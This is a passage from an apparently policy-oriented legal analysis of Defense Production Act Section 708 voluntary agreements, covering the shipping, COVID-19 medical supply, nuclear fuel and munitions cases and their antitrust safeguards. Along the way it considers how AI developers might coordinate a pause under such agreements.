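In return for enrolling in VISA, companies get priority for defense cargo in peacetime rather than a payment from the government. The Defense Department turns first to participants' American-flag ships, then to other American-flag ships, and last to foreign-owned ships. A company that wants peacetime defense contracts is expected to commit at least half of its American-flag capacity to Stage III, and it can improve its chances by committing more than the minimum to Stages I and II.

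If the military activates a company's ships, it pays for them under a contract negotiated beforehand. The government also provides war-risk insurance when companies can't buy it on reasonable terms.

Cargo priority seems to matter more to shipping companies than the antitrust defense does. When the Maritime Administration requested comments on a new tanker agreement, four of the six submissions asked for incentives to carry government cargo in peacetime. The agency replied that participants would get the same kind of priority as in VISA.

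### The tanker agreement

The tanker agreement originated in the Korean War and has lapsed at least once. The Maritime Administration's *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007) replaced a text from 1983. The next version, published in 2008, expired in 2013. Its successor, the Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022), took effect on November 7, 2022, and runs for five years.

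Tanker companies went nine years without a voluntary agreement to protect them. The Maritime Administration published a draft in November 2019 and held a hearing the following August, but the Attorney General's finding did not appear until October 2022. Officials therefore took about three years to turn the draft into a working agreement, even though they were replacing one the government had used for decades.

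The tanker agreement has no stages. The head of Transportation Command can activate some or all of it, with the Defense Secretary's approval, if there is a "tanker capacity emergency". Such an emergency exists when the command can't get enough tankers for forces overseas through the charter market or other voluntary arrangements. The President doesn't have to declare an emergency.

Each company without a tanker subsidy then contributes according to its share of the participants' total tonnage. Suppose the participants control 600,000 tons and the military needs 120,000. A company with 300,000 tons would owe 60,000. Many of these tankers carry about 50,000 tons, so the company couldn't supply exactly that amount. The agreement therefore lets the Maritime Administration accept a little more or less. The government pays the market rate, which the command's contracting officer determines.

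Participants also agree to lend tankers to one another when the Maritime Administration asks. This spreads the burden, so that one company doesn't lose most of its fleet while its rivals keep serving their customers. Without an antitrust defense, a plaintiff might call this arrangement an agreement among competitors to share out capacity.

The tanker agreement covers a much smaller share of its industry than VISA does. In April 2026, it covered 14 of the fleet's 75 tankers, operated by six groups of companies. Those 14 had a combined deadweight of about 566,000 tons, or 12 percent of the fleet's total. One of the six commenters had suggested admitting only tankers in international trade, but the Maritime Administration refused because it wanted as many suitable ships as possible. Yet none of the 56 tankers eligible for trade between American ports had been enrolled.

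Some of those 56 tankers carry crude oil and would be of little use for delivering fuel to troops. Many of the others are suitable, but their owners probably have enough commercial work in a market closed to foreign ships, so priority for defense cargo gives them little reason to join.

### Has the military ever activated VISA?

As of February 2021, the military had never activated VISA, despite the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq (Kok 2021). The Maritime Administration explains in a pamphlet (2022) that participants had always volunteered enough ships without activation.

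That could mean VISA works well, because companies volunteer knowing that the military could otherwise call on them. But they might also have volunteered simply because the work paid. Both statements predate the 2026 war in the Middle East, so they can't show whether volunteers were enough in that war. The war caused major disruption to the command's logistics network, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026).

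VISA also offers only limited evidence about antitrust law because, as of 2022, it had never been activated. Its participants have planned together for decades, but they had not yet used its stages to divide up wartime work.

### What companies may plan together

VISA's participants plan through a Joint Planning Advisory Group, which the Maritime Administration and Transportation Command co-chair. Every participant has a seat, as does maritime labor. The group studies what the military would need, identifies ships that could provide it, and recommends ways to move the cargo. The tanker agreement has a similar body, the Tanker Requirements Committee.

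Neither group may discuss or negotiate contracts between the companies and the Defense Department. The companies' prices for commercial customers are not part of either group's work, so a discussion of those prices among competitors at a meeting would fall outside the agreement's scope.

Under the tanker agreement, companies generally don't share sensitive information directly with one another, and the chairs may ask them to do so only when necessary and under close supervision. This wording closely follows FEMA's 2020 agreement on medical supplies. VISA has no equivalent rule, although it protects companies' confidential data from public disclosure.

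In January 2021, more than 80 officials, shipping executives and union representatives spent five hours discussing how activating VISA would work. The government presented a step-by-step guide, and the companies suggested changes to it. The companies did not need to tell one another their prices for any of this.

Some meetings are secret, such as a two-day exercise at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois in June 2015, which participants needed a security clearance and an invitation to attend. Section 708 requires officials to announce a closed meeting within ten days, but the Maritime Administration's notice, *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Table Top Exercise* (2015), appeared four weeks after the exercise ended. A company probably wouldn't lose its defense because of the delay, since the defense depends on the company's own compliance, but a plaintiff could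 cite the delay as evidence of poor supervision.

Companies that want to work together more closely need a separate carrier coordination agreement. Suppose the military takes three ships from one company's route to the Gulf. The company might arrange for a rival to carry its customers' containers until the ships return. VISA allows this, and also lets companies share terminals and equipment or coordinate their sailings. To get the Section 708 defense, the companies need the Maritime Administration to approve each coordination agreement and the Attorney General to make a separate finding. They can get both in advance, but they can't use the agreement until the military activates a stage or asks for volunteers.

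Shipping companies need this protection less than most industries would, because they can get an antitrust exemption for many agreements on international routes by filing them with the Federal Maritime Commission under the Shipping Act of 1984.

Both Maritime Administration agreements also describe the defenses inaccurately. The tanker agreement still uses the pre-1991 wording, under which a company must have "fully complied" with the Act. It also adds a requirement that participants show they acted at the direction of one of the two agencies. VISA's text extends the breach-of-contract defense to action taken shortly before an emergency, although Section 708 covers only action taken "during an emergency". An agency can't enlarge a defense that Congress wrote, so a court might reject the defense if a company relied on VISA's text and diverted a ship a week early.

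### Renewing VISA

VISA began with the Maritime Administration's October 1995 notice, *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (1995). The Defense Department approved it as a sealift program on January 30, 1997, and a two-year version took effect that February. Officials have kept renewing it, with five-year terms since Congress changed the limit in 2009. The present term runs from October 1, 2024, to October 1, 2029.

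The government has not always published the renewals on time. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (2014) appeared on October 29, 2014, after the previous term had ended on October 1. In 2024, the head of the Antitrust Division made the required finding on September 26, five days before the old term ended, but the Federal Register did not publish it until October 2. The Maritime Administration's notice followed on October 18.

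Section 708 requires officials to publish the documents renewing an agreement immediately before it expires. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) lapsed in 2024 and that participants had no antitrust defense for what they did afterward. A court might excuse a one-day delay in publishing a finding made on time, and companies on standby do little that anyone would sue over. Competitors who worked together every day would face more legal risk from such a gap.

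### A direct threat without a war

Each time officials renew VISA, they have to justify it again. The direct-threat finding in the 2024 text is one sentence that repeats the statute's wording and names no enemy, war or emergency. The tanker agreement's finding is almost identical.

The statute allows these agreements in peacetime because it sets a low threshold and counts threats to "preparedness programs" as well as to the country itself. If the military depends on commercial ships but has no firm promise of them, its plans for a future war are at risk even in peacetime. That risk persists, so officials can make the same finding every five years. The United States was at war for much of VISA's history, but the agreement started before those wars and does not depend on them.

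The repeated findings are good evidence of how officials read Section 708, but weaker evidence of how a court would, because nobody seems to have challenged them. Congress has also endorsed this use of the law. Separate statutes require owners of subsidized cargo ships and tankers to join an emergency preparedness agreement, and the Maritime Administration uses VISA and the tanker agreement to meet that requirement. A judge would be reluctant to find that no threat justified a program Congress had ordered. AI developers could cite the same low threshold, but they have no comparable statute.

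The sealift and tanker agreements are also easy to justify as serving the national defense. The FTC uses a promise of ships to the Defense Department as its example of what Section 708 is for. The military is the customer and says how many ships it needs, and the agreements increase the number it can get.

Civilian customers might see an activation less favorably, since the military would be taking ships that normally carry their goods. In Stage III, these could include ships that serve Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico. The Maritime Administration has to warn the military if the commitments to Stages I and II would seriously harm essential shipping. While their own ships are away, companies can use foreign ships for some government cargo and can ask for waivers to use foreign ships between American ports. The foreign ships are meant to replace the capacity that civilians lose. A coordinated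 pause by AI developers could not replace what their customers lose, because its purpose would be to keep certain models off the market.

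## COVID-19 medical supplies, 2020 to 2025

The shipping agreements let companies plan years before an emergency, but in 2020 the government tried to create a new voluntary agreement during one. FEMA spent most of that year bringing together companies that made and distributed medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed seven agencies in *Defense Production Act* (June 2025). Of those, only FEMA made a new agreement between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

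### The executive order and the distributors' letter

On March 27, 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency, President Trump signed Executive Order 13911. It gave the Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Homeland Security the power to sponsor voluntary agreements on medical supplies. Homeland Security delegated its power to the head of FEMA on April 1.

Medical distributors needed legal cover sooner than FEMA could provide it. On March 30, 2020, McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, seeking "urgent help" so that they could cooperate on deliveries. The department and the FTC had just promised to answer COVID-19 requests within seven days, as Toto and colleagues noted at the time. The Justice Department (2020) replied on April 4, five days after the request.

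The distributors proposed to help FEMA and HHS find new suppliers, clear bottlenecks at foreign suppliers and rush supplies to places FEMA designated as hotspots. They would also help the agencies understand and negotiate prices. Some of this work had already begun, including Project Airbridge, a series of government-organized flights that brought supplies from abroad. The department doesn't usually review conduct that is already under way, but it made an exception because of the emergency.

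Officials would direct most of the work, but the companies said they would sometimes have to deal with one another when no official was on the call or email chain. They promised not to use these contacts to raise prices or cut output, and to make all reasonable efforts to give sensitive information only to the agency that asked for it. The letter was looser on supervision than Section 708, which requires a federal employee at every meeting held to carry out an agreement.

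The department relied on court decisions that protect private companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their conduct and an agency supervises it. In the department's view, distributing supplies on FEMA's terms met both conditions. Where FEMA only asked for help, the department weighed the benefit of getting supplies to Americans faster. It said it did not "presently" intend to challenge the companies. The letter lasted one year, and the companies could ask for another.

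If a state or a customer had sued anyway, the distributors could have cited the same court decisions, but the department's view of those decisions would not have bound the judge. Still, Toto and colleagues point out that the department had never indicted a party to a business review, and that judges had dismissed civil suits over conduct that a review covered. The distributors were also increasing supply at the government's request, so few customers had a reason to sue. A letter about a coordinated pause would reassure AI developers much less, because customers who lost access to a product would have a reason to sue.

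Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) raised the concern that companies in concentrated markets might find it easier to coordinate after the crisis. The distributors had agreed to tell the Justice Department when they ended the collaboration and to work with it on sealing off sensitive material, but neither promise could undo the new relationships among their staff.

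### From the order to the agreement

FEMA published its voluntary agreement on August 17, 2020, 143 days after the executive order. Companies waited even longer for a plan of action that allowed them to do much together.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | The President signs Executive Order 13911 | 0 |
| April 4 | The Justice Department answers the distributors | 8 |
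| May 12 | FEMA announces a public meeting | 46 |
| May 21 | FEMA holds the meeting | 55 |
| June 5 | The comment period closes | 70 |
| July 31 | The Attorney General makes the required finding | 126 |
| August 17 | The finding and the agreement appear in the Federal Register | 143 |
| October 13 | Participants hold the first meeting to carry out the agreement | 200 |
| December 8 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action | 256 |

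According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA administrator Pete Gaynor said at the May meeting that the agreement would give companies space to talk about supply bottlenecks, poor distribution methods and new sources of production. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, asked to join the agreement, MedTech Dive reported, but FEMA said only that it would invite relevant organizations. FEMA received 34 public comments on its draft.

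Under the draft, as the Congressional Research Service described it, the main committee of officials and companies would have shared information and cooperated in making and allocating supplies. The final August agreement allowed specific actions only under plans of action and barred the main committee from "widespread or collective exchange of information". FEMA allowed such exchanges only in smaller sub-committees working under a plan.

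In August 2020, then, participants had an agreement that let them do little except prepare for the next round of approvals.

FEMA officials told GAO that the law's mandatory waiting periods partly caused the delays. In November 2024, FEMA asked Congress to make those periods more flexible in emergencies. The existing emergency exception would have been hard to use because it applies when an event damages critical infrastructure, and a virus mainly harms people.

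But the waiting periods explain at most 17 of the 143 days, ten for the consultation with the antitrust agencies and seven for notice of the meeting. FEMA already had rules for voluntary agreements, so it didn't have to write any.

The longest gaps were the 46 days before FEMA announced the meeting and the 56 days between the end of the comment period and the Attorney General's finding. The statute sets no deadline for that finding. The published notices don't show how much of those 56 days FEMA spent rewriting the agreement and how much the Justice Department spent reviewing it. Attorney General William Barr's letter to FEMA, which the Department of Justice dates to July 31, was published 17 days later.

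Counting from the executive order also understates the government's delay. Homeland Security had held a general power to sponsor agreements since 2012 and delegated it to FEMA's administrator in 2017, so FEMA could have started in January or February, when the disease was already spreading. Shorter waiting periods would help in the next emergency, but probably less than an early start and a deadline for the Attorney General.

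### Six plans of action

FEMA adopted six plans of action under the agreement, all for COVID-19:

| Plan of action | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Personal protective equipment | December 8, 2020 | Respirators, gloves, gowns, and eye and face coverings |
| Diagnostic test kits | May 24, 2021 | Tests and their components |
| Drug products | May 24, 2021 | Drugs, their ingredients and associated devices |
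| Medical devices | May 24, 2021 | Making and distributing devices |
| Medical gases | May 24, 2021 | Making and distributing gases |
| Multimodal supply chains | February 7, 2022 | Transport of healthcare supplies |

The May 2021 plans could take effect once the Department of Justice published its findings on May 24. The Federal Register (2021) published their full texts on May 28, 14 months after the executive order. FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022), the last plan, dealt with moving supplies rather than making them.

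Companies could join only by invitation. A January 2021 FEMA fact sheet describes the participants as a wide range of distributors, manufacturers, industry associations and others with relevant expertise. FEMA chose some participants for each plan's sub-committees. Participants paid their own expenses, and FEMA or the Attorney General could remove them at any time.

The plan for protective equipment had five sub-committees. One worked out how much equipment the country needed, and each of the others dealt with one type of product, such as gloves. FEMA could add a sub-committee only if it covered a single, well-defined category of equipment and the sub-committee on needs had recommended it.

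### What competitors could do together

The Federal Register's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2020), which contains FEMA's plan for protective equipment, distinguishes everyday work from work in "exigent circumstances". The FEMA official in charge had to decide whether such circumstances existed. They required an actual or expected shortage that the market probably could not relieve in time, with immediate and substantial harm likely if nobody intervened.

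In ordinary conditions, the companies mostly gave advice, and FEMA made the decisions. The companies could help FEMA identify critical products, check its demand forecasts, judge where the country needed more factories and suggest which users should get supplies first. They could also help weigh competing requests, for example from hospitals and police departments.

In exigent circumstances, companies could work together at FEMA's direction to remove overlaps in their customers' orders, their own purchases and their deliveries. Suppose a hospital needs 10,000 masks and orders 10,000 from each of three distributors, hoping that one order arrives. The distributors see demand for 30,000 masks, and two of them may set aside supplies that another hospital needs. They could compare orders and agree that one of them will serve the hospital. But unless they had legal protection, a plaintiff could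 accuse them of exchanging customer information and then dividing the market.

The companies could also help FEMA allocate equipment nationwide or within a region, but only in exigent circumstances, and FEMA made the final decision. The Justice Department, after consulting the FTC, was to review and agree to emergency measures "in all possible instances". That wording allowed FEMA to act first if there was no time to get the department's agreement.

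The plan for protective equipment considerably narrowed the main agreement's catch-all clause for other activities. The Justice Department and the FTC had to review and approve any such activity, and the sub-committee's members had to agree to it. A company acting on an unusual request could therefore be more confident that officials had considered it first.

The plan barred companies from using the sub-committees to negotiate or discuss contracts with the federal government. Otherwise, rivals might have coordinated their bids in meetings with the government. Companies could still discuss how to use existing and potential contracts to get supplies where they were needed. The plan did not include setting prices among the permitted activities, and it listed ongoing competition as one of its objectives.

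### How FEMA handled sensitive data

The plan treated prices, costs, customer lists, stock levels, production capacity and much else as competitively sensitive. What FEMA could do with such information depended on who would see it next:

| Recipient | Form of the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, through FEMA | Combined and anonymized as far as possible | The recipient needs it, and the Justice Department and FTC approve |
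| Other participants, directly from a rival | May identify the company | Exigent circumstances, a specific request from FEMA after consulting the antitrust agencies, and safeguards they can audit |
| White House officials and state governors | Combined by county where possible | The recipient needs it, and the antitrust agencies approve |
| The public | Fully anonymized and combined at least to state level | The antitrust agencies approve |

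FEMA could request a direct exchange only if going through FEMA would be impractical or would threaten the result. It also had to limit the exchange to the companies whose participation was necessary.

A company could ask FEMA not to show its data to other participants, and FEMA promised to respect reasonable requests as far as it could. If someone asked for the data under the Freedom of Information Act, the company had ten working days to object. Companies had to send sensitive material securely, for instance in an encrypted file with the password sent separately. Recipients could use the material only for the plan and had to take steps to prevent misuse, such as tracking its use.

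These rules addressed a weakness of the early oil agreements, in which companies supplied the figures and then proposed the solution together. FEMA still depended on what companies told it, but it could compare their separate reports before showing them a combined total. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to give a sponsoring agency sensitive test results without sharing them with rivals. The agency would need staff who could understand the results and notice inconsistencies among them.

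### Meetings in later surges

The first sub-committee meetings on protective equipment took place in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), while infections were rising toward their winter peak. By then, the distributors had been working under their Justice Department letter for eight months.

FEMA used the agreement again during the 2021 Delta variant surge, holding at least six meetings between September 7 and October 7. The first two, listed in the Federal Register (2021), covered all five plans then in force. FEMA's *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* lists two more, on September 21 and 23. The last two, on September 30 and October 7, took half an hour each.

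One aim of those short meetings was to ask participants "targeted questions for situational awareness" (Federal Register, 2021). Half an hour would be enough for an official to learn that a product was running short, but hardly enough for competitors to work out who should supply whom. At this stage, FEMA seems to have used the companies mainly as a source of information. The FEMA Administrator or a delegate chaired the meetings, and representatives of the Attorney General and of the FTC chair attended, so the participants would have had good evidence of active supervision if anyone had sued.

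Participants in the transport plan met on March 2, 2022. FEMA scheduled six more meetings, every two weeks from March 16 to May 25, but canceled them all. FEMA explained in *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2022) that transport had improved somewhat and that other efforts were already addressing the group's draft recommendations. The notice appeared on May 12, after five of the six dates had passed. FEMA had also scheduled meetings under the agreement for March 24 and April 7, according to the Federal Register (2022).

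### GAO's review

FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement was well intended but came too late to have a meaningful impact, and that it duplicated other work. GAO did not try to measure how many masks or tests the agreement had delivered. Still, the FEMA officials' criticism is somewhat credible because FEMA had little reason to play down its own program. FEMA's reason for canceling the transport meetings also supports the complaint about duplication.

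The government had found other ways to deal with shortages long before the first plan was ready. In April 2020, the President used the compulsory powers in Title I to control the distribution of scarce medical supplies, mainly to prevent hoarding and exports. HHS required two American companies to sell it imported masks. Agencies also began meeting that spring because their priority orders were conflicting. More than ten companies with such orders were trying to buy the same meltblown fabric, used in N95 masks.

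For most companies, the stronger defense in Section 708 was probably not worth starting again under stricter rules. The distributors already had the Justice Department's letter, and companies had learned to work with FEMA one at a time. The agreement might still have helped competitors who needed to compare their plans, because neither an order to sell masks nor a meeting of officials protects them when they do.

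Of the other agencies GAO spoke to, Transportation valued its two voluntary agreements on shipping because they regularly brought companies and the military together to plan. The five that had not used Section 708 said they had other ways to coordinate with industry or were still considering how agreements might help them prepare.

Their answers fit the experience of 2020. Section 708 is much better suited to a danger that officials can foresee than to one that has already arrived. AI developers who wanted to pause together after an alarming test result would need approval for both the agreement and a detailed plan beforehand. If only the agreement were in place, they could have to wait for approval of the plan, as the medical companies did in August 2020.

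### Expiry in August 2025

FEMA wrote the main agreement to cover any pandemic, so it could have remained useful after COVID-19. Because the plans were narrower, a new disease would have required new ones, but FEMA would not have had to negotiate the main agreement again.

The agreement was due to end on August 17, 2025, five years after it took effect, unless officials renewed it. They appear not to have published a renewal or an earlier termination, so it almost certainly expired on that date. The plan for protective equipment had the same end date, and the other plans no longer had an agreement to carry out. To protect medical suppliers under Section 708 in another pandemic, the government would have to start over by getting the Attorney General's permission to talk to them.

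## Nuclear fuel and munitions since 2025

As FEMA's medical agreement neared its end in 2025, the Energy Department was preparing an agreement for companies that make and use nuclear fuel. Those companies now have an approved agreement and three plans of action. In June 2026, President Trump invoked Section 708 again, this time for munitions, but no draft agreement for munitions makers appears to have been published.

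### Why the President wanted a nuclear agreement

Several companies usually handle nuclear fuel before it reaches a reactor. Mines and mills produce uranium concentrate, a converter turns it into a gas, and an enricher raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors split. Other plants then turn the gas into solid fuel. American power companies import nearly all their uranium concentrate. Many new reactor designs need more highly enriched fuel, and in early 2025 Russia had a monopoly on producing it commercially. The Energy Department cited both facts in the preamble to its procedural rules, now in the eCFR.

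President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (Federal Register, 2025), on May 23, 2025. In it, he called the country's nuclear fuel infrastructure "severely atrophied" and noted that 87 percent of reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries. He also cited energy independence, the need for uninterruptible power for national security, and a global race to dominate AI.

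The order gave the Energy Department 30 days to start seeking agreements with domestic nuclear companies. It mentioned "cooperative procurement" of enriched uranium first, including uranium the government needs for naval reactors and nuclear weapons. It also called for joint planning at every stage from milling to recycling spent fuel.

Cooperative procurement could help get enrichment plants built. An enrichment company needs firm orders before it can finance a plant, and a reactor developer has trouble selling reactors until it can promise fuel for them. If a plant needs orders for 50 tons a year and five developers each need 10 tons, they can get it built only by ordering together, which means agreeing on how much to buy and probably on what to pay. Antitrust law also protects sellers from cartels of buyers, so the enricher could accuse the developers of holding down the price.

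The order favored companies that had already reached milestones such as an approved safety design report or the ability to pay for their own fuel. These companies are more likely to use the fuel they order. But a smaller developer left out of a joint purchase could fall further behind, and Section 708 requires the participants to be reasonably representative of their industry.

The Department of Energy soon put less emphasis on buying. Its *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025) includes a question about whether the goal was "really group procurement", since officials were mostly discussing consultation. The department replied that the goal was to secure capacity throughout the fuel chain.

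### 210 days to the first clearance

The Justice Department published its first finding on the nuclear agreement 210 days after the President signed the order. FEMA took 143 days to get its agreement during the pandemic.

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | The President signs Executive Order 14302 | 0 |
| August 22 | The Energy Department announces the consortium | 91 |
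| September 24 | The department's rules take effect | 124 |
| October 23 | The department holds a public meeting | 153 |
| November 17 | It publishes a draft agreement | 178 |
| December 12 | The head of the Antitrust Division makes the required finding | 203 |
| December 19 | The finding appears in the Federal Register | 210 |
| April 23, 2026 | Findings on a revised agreement and its plans of action appear | 335 |

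The Antitrust Division made its finding 18 days after the comment period closed, compared with 56 days in 2020. The Energy Department lost more time at the start of the process, when it had to write rules that FEMA already had. It originally planned the public meeting for October 14, according to its *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025), but held it nine days later.

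The public had only one week to comment on the draft agreement (Department of Energy, *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment*, 2025). That was enough time for a company that had followed the project since August, but probably not for a customer or small supplier that had just heard of it. The department had also held the October meeting at the offices of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (Department of Energy, 2025).

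### How the Justice Department justified its finding

Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, found that no less anticompetitive alternative could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose, as the statute requires. The Federal Register (2025) notice describes that purpose, mentions the Energy Department's certification and her consultation with the FTC chair, and gives her conclusion. It does not discuss any alternative, and neither does the April notice on the revised agreement.

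There were alternatives to an agreement among companies. The order itself allows the Energy Secretary to support the consortium's purchases with guarantees and forward contracts, which are promises to buy later. If the government promised to buy a new plant's output and resell it, the five reactor developers in the example above would not have to agree on anything.

The Energy Department came closest to addressing alternatives in the preamble to its rules. It noted that Congress had already banned Russian uranium imports and redirected $2.72 billion to domestic enrichment, but called these steps insufficient. This is a good argument for doing more, but it doesn't explain why competitors need to work together.

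A better explanation would be that companies in the fuel chain need to coordinate, and money alone doesn't let them do that. An enricher must know how much uranium the converters will deliver and what type of fuel the reactors will need, and a mistake at one stage can leave a plant idle at the next. Slater may have accepted this argument, but the published notice doesn't include it.

She was also reviewing a project that the President had ordered. He asked the Attorney General only to "consider" making the finding, but he also told officials to take all necessary and appropriate steps to form the agreements. A refusal would have been lawful but politically awkward.

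The notice's summary uses the correct test, for a voluntary agreement, but its account of Slater's letter mistakenly quotes the test for a plan of action, although she had no plan to approve. The Department of Justice made the same mistake in its April notice on the revised agreement. A plaintiff could argue that neither notice records a finding on the agreement itself. The argument would probably fail because the summaries are clear, but companies should not have to rely on a judge overlooking a drafting error.

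### Who may join

Membership is open to any American company in the nuclear fuel cycle, as well as companies that use the fuel or build fuel facilities, but the Department of Energy has to approve each one. A company's ultimate owner may be foreign. Universities and think tanks do not qualify, although committees may invite outside experts as observers. Membership is free, but members pay their own expenses.

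Under the November 2025 draft, each participant needed an invitation from the consortium's chair. A member could lose its vote or its place if it attended fewer than 75 percent of scheduled meetings or failed to hand in required work on time, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Eases Up on Nuclear Pact Paperwork for Emergencies* (2025). This rule would discourage companies from joining just to learn about their rivals' plans, but it is harder on small companies, which have fewer people to send.

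By April 2026, the consortium included more than 90 companies. Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance* names some of the signatories, including the uranium producer Cameco, the enricher Centrus, the reactor developers Oklo and NuScale, and the power companies Constellation and Vistra.

The consortium therefore includes both buyers and sellers of fuel. Power companies have reason to object if fuel suppliers try to push up prices, which makes it harder for the suppliers to use the meetings to run a cartel. But the two groups could agree on long-term arrangements that suit them both and leave outsiders without fuel or customers.

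### What the three plans cover

The Energy Department originally planned seven committees, as the Department of Energy's *DPA708 Info Session for U.S. Nuclear Companies* (2025) explained to the industry. The revised agreement has three, each with its own plan of action:

| Plan of action | Subcommittees |
|---|---|
| Material Sufficiency | Mining and milling; conversion; enrichment |
| Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization | Fabrication and deconversion; recycling and reprocessing; reactors |
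| Human Mobilization | Workforce development; supply chain; economics and finance |

The Justice Department cleared all three plans on April 23, the same day as the revised agreement. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists these subjects but not what the companies may do about them. It also mentions a "Uranium Fuel Infrastructure Resilience Mechanism" without explaining it.

The draft agreement described the protected conduct more broadly. It offered companies working under a plan a "safe harbor" to exchange information, collaborate and "adjust commercial operations" for particular products and services, according to a passage quoted in Nuclear News' *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025). A converter might, for example, postpone maintenance so that an enricher doesn't run out of material. The same words could also describe a cut in output, so a company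 would need to check that its plan clearly covered what it intended to do.

Discussing prices is a particular risk. When companies asked whether one purpose was to share prices, the department answered that Section 708 permits "some sharing of information" where necessary for the order's purposes, and told each company to get its own legal advice. That answer left unclear whether companies may discuss prices, so a cautious company would keep them out of its meetings unless the plan expressly allowed them.

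Pay creates a similar problem for the workforce subcommittee. Its members could plan joint training for welders or reactor operators with little antitrust risk, but they also compete to hire those workers. An agreement between employers to hold down wages can be illegal per se, like an agreement to fix prices.

### Safeguards and supervision

The Justice Department's notices attach no conditions to the approvals. The safeguards are in the statute, the department's rules and the agreement, so it isn't clear which ones the antitrust agencies insisted on.

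The November draft put the Energy Department's top nuclear official in charge. *DOE releases draft agreement for nuclear fuel cycle consortium* (Rorie, 2025) reports that the draft also gave the Justice Department and the FTC seats on a steering committee, alongside industry members and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department would publish a list of participants every year.

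The draft's rules on sensitive data, including what departing companies should do with it, were much like FEMA's in 2020. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes supervised sharing that limits direct exchange between participants.

These rules are sensible, but the department also told companies they would run much of the project themselves. According to its FAQ, a department official would generally convene each committee, while industry representatives might help lead subcommittees and working groups. The committees' work would have to be "driven by industry", and each group would choose its own goals.

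Relying on companies makes practical sense because they know more than officials about how to run an enrichment plant, but it puts their antitrust defense at risk, since that defense depends on active government supervision. If a working group wrote a plan and an official simply signed it, a plaintiff could quote the department's description of the project to argue that the companies had supervised themselves.

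In a notice dated April 9, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) disclosed a series of meetings about the agreement and future plans. The department had closed them to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Most took place in March, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE's Secret Huddles Shape America's Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2026). The notice missed Section 708's ten-day deadline for any meeting before March 30.

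As of March, the Justice Department had not cleared any plans of action, so companies at those meetings had protection for developing a plan but probably not for carrying one out.

### What the consortium has done so far

On April 23, the day its plans were cleared, the consortium held an open meeting in Washington and announced a campaign called "3 by 33". The Department of Energy (2026) listed the campaign's three goals for 2033: a secure and competitively priced domestic fuel supply; faster deployment of advanced reactors, along with recycling of their fuel; and a study of how the Defense Production Act could help with workers, finance and innovation. The companies were to work in 60-day "sprints".

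The department did not say how much uranium the companies should mine or enrich, so it will be hard to tell whether the campaign has succeeded. It has announced goals, committees and members, but has not yet credited the consortium with a new plant or a delivery of fuel. This is unsurprising, since a fuel plant takes years to license and build. Companies might have announced some of the same projects without the agreement, and the department will need to separate those from the consortium's own results.

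The Energy Department published the approved agreement on July 6, 2026, according to an article in Advisor Perspectives. The company behind the article earns fees from an index of nuclear stocks, and it tells investors that the program has "direct antitrust immunity". The Justice Department more accurately called the protection a "limited antitrust defense" in its announcement, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary*. It also said it would lead the monitoring of the consortium with the FTC and the Energy Department.

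The agreement's first five-year term ends before 2033, so officials will have to renew it for the companies to finish the campaign under Section 708.

### The munitions memorandum

On June 11, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum to the Defense Secretary. Unlike the nuclear order, the memorandum contains an express direct-threat finding that uses Section 708's wording.

The memorandum, published in the Federal Register on June 17, cites "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base", including limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, parts that take a long time to obtain, and related bottlenecks. The President says these may impair the country's ability to produce and expand its supply of munitions, missiles and other equipment. Rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the parts in shortest supply, according to *Donald Trump invokes defense production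 act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The war with Iran had made the shortages more urgent, though the memorandum doesn't mention the war. In April, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions, including the Tomahawk missile, in the campaign, according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act Amid Munitions Production Crisis*.

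The President also delegated to the Defense Secretary his power to make voluntary agreements, subject to the usual consultation with the antitrust agencies. The Secretary could already claim this power under the 2012 order, but the new delegation removes any doubt for munitions.

The finding concerns munitions, but the delegation covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and names no industry. The Defense Secretary might therefore try to use the delegation for other industries, perhaps even AI. A plaintiff would reply that a shortage of rocket motors is not evidence of a threat from another industry.

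### Suppliers that could "essentially collude"

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, explained the plan at a public event on June 16. He said the government would present supply problems to the companies and let them "communicate and work together, essentially collude". He had been pushing the idea for nine months, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*.

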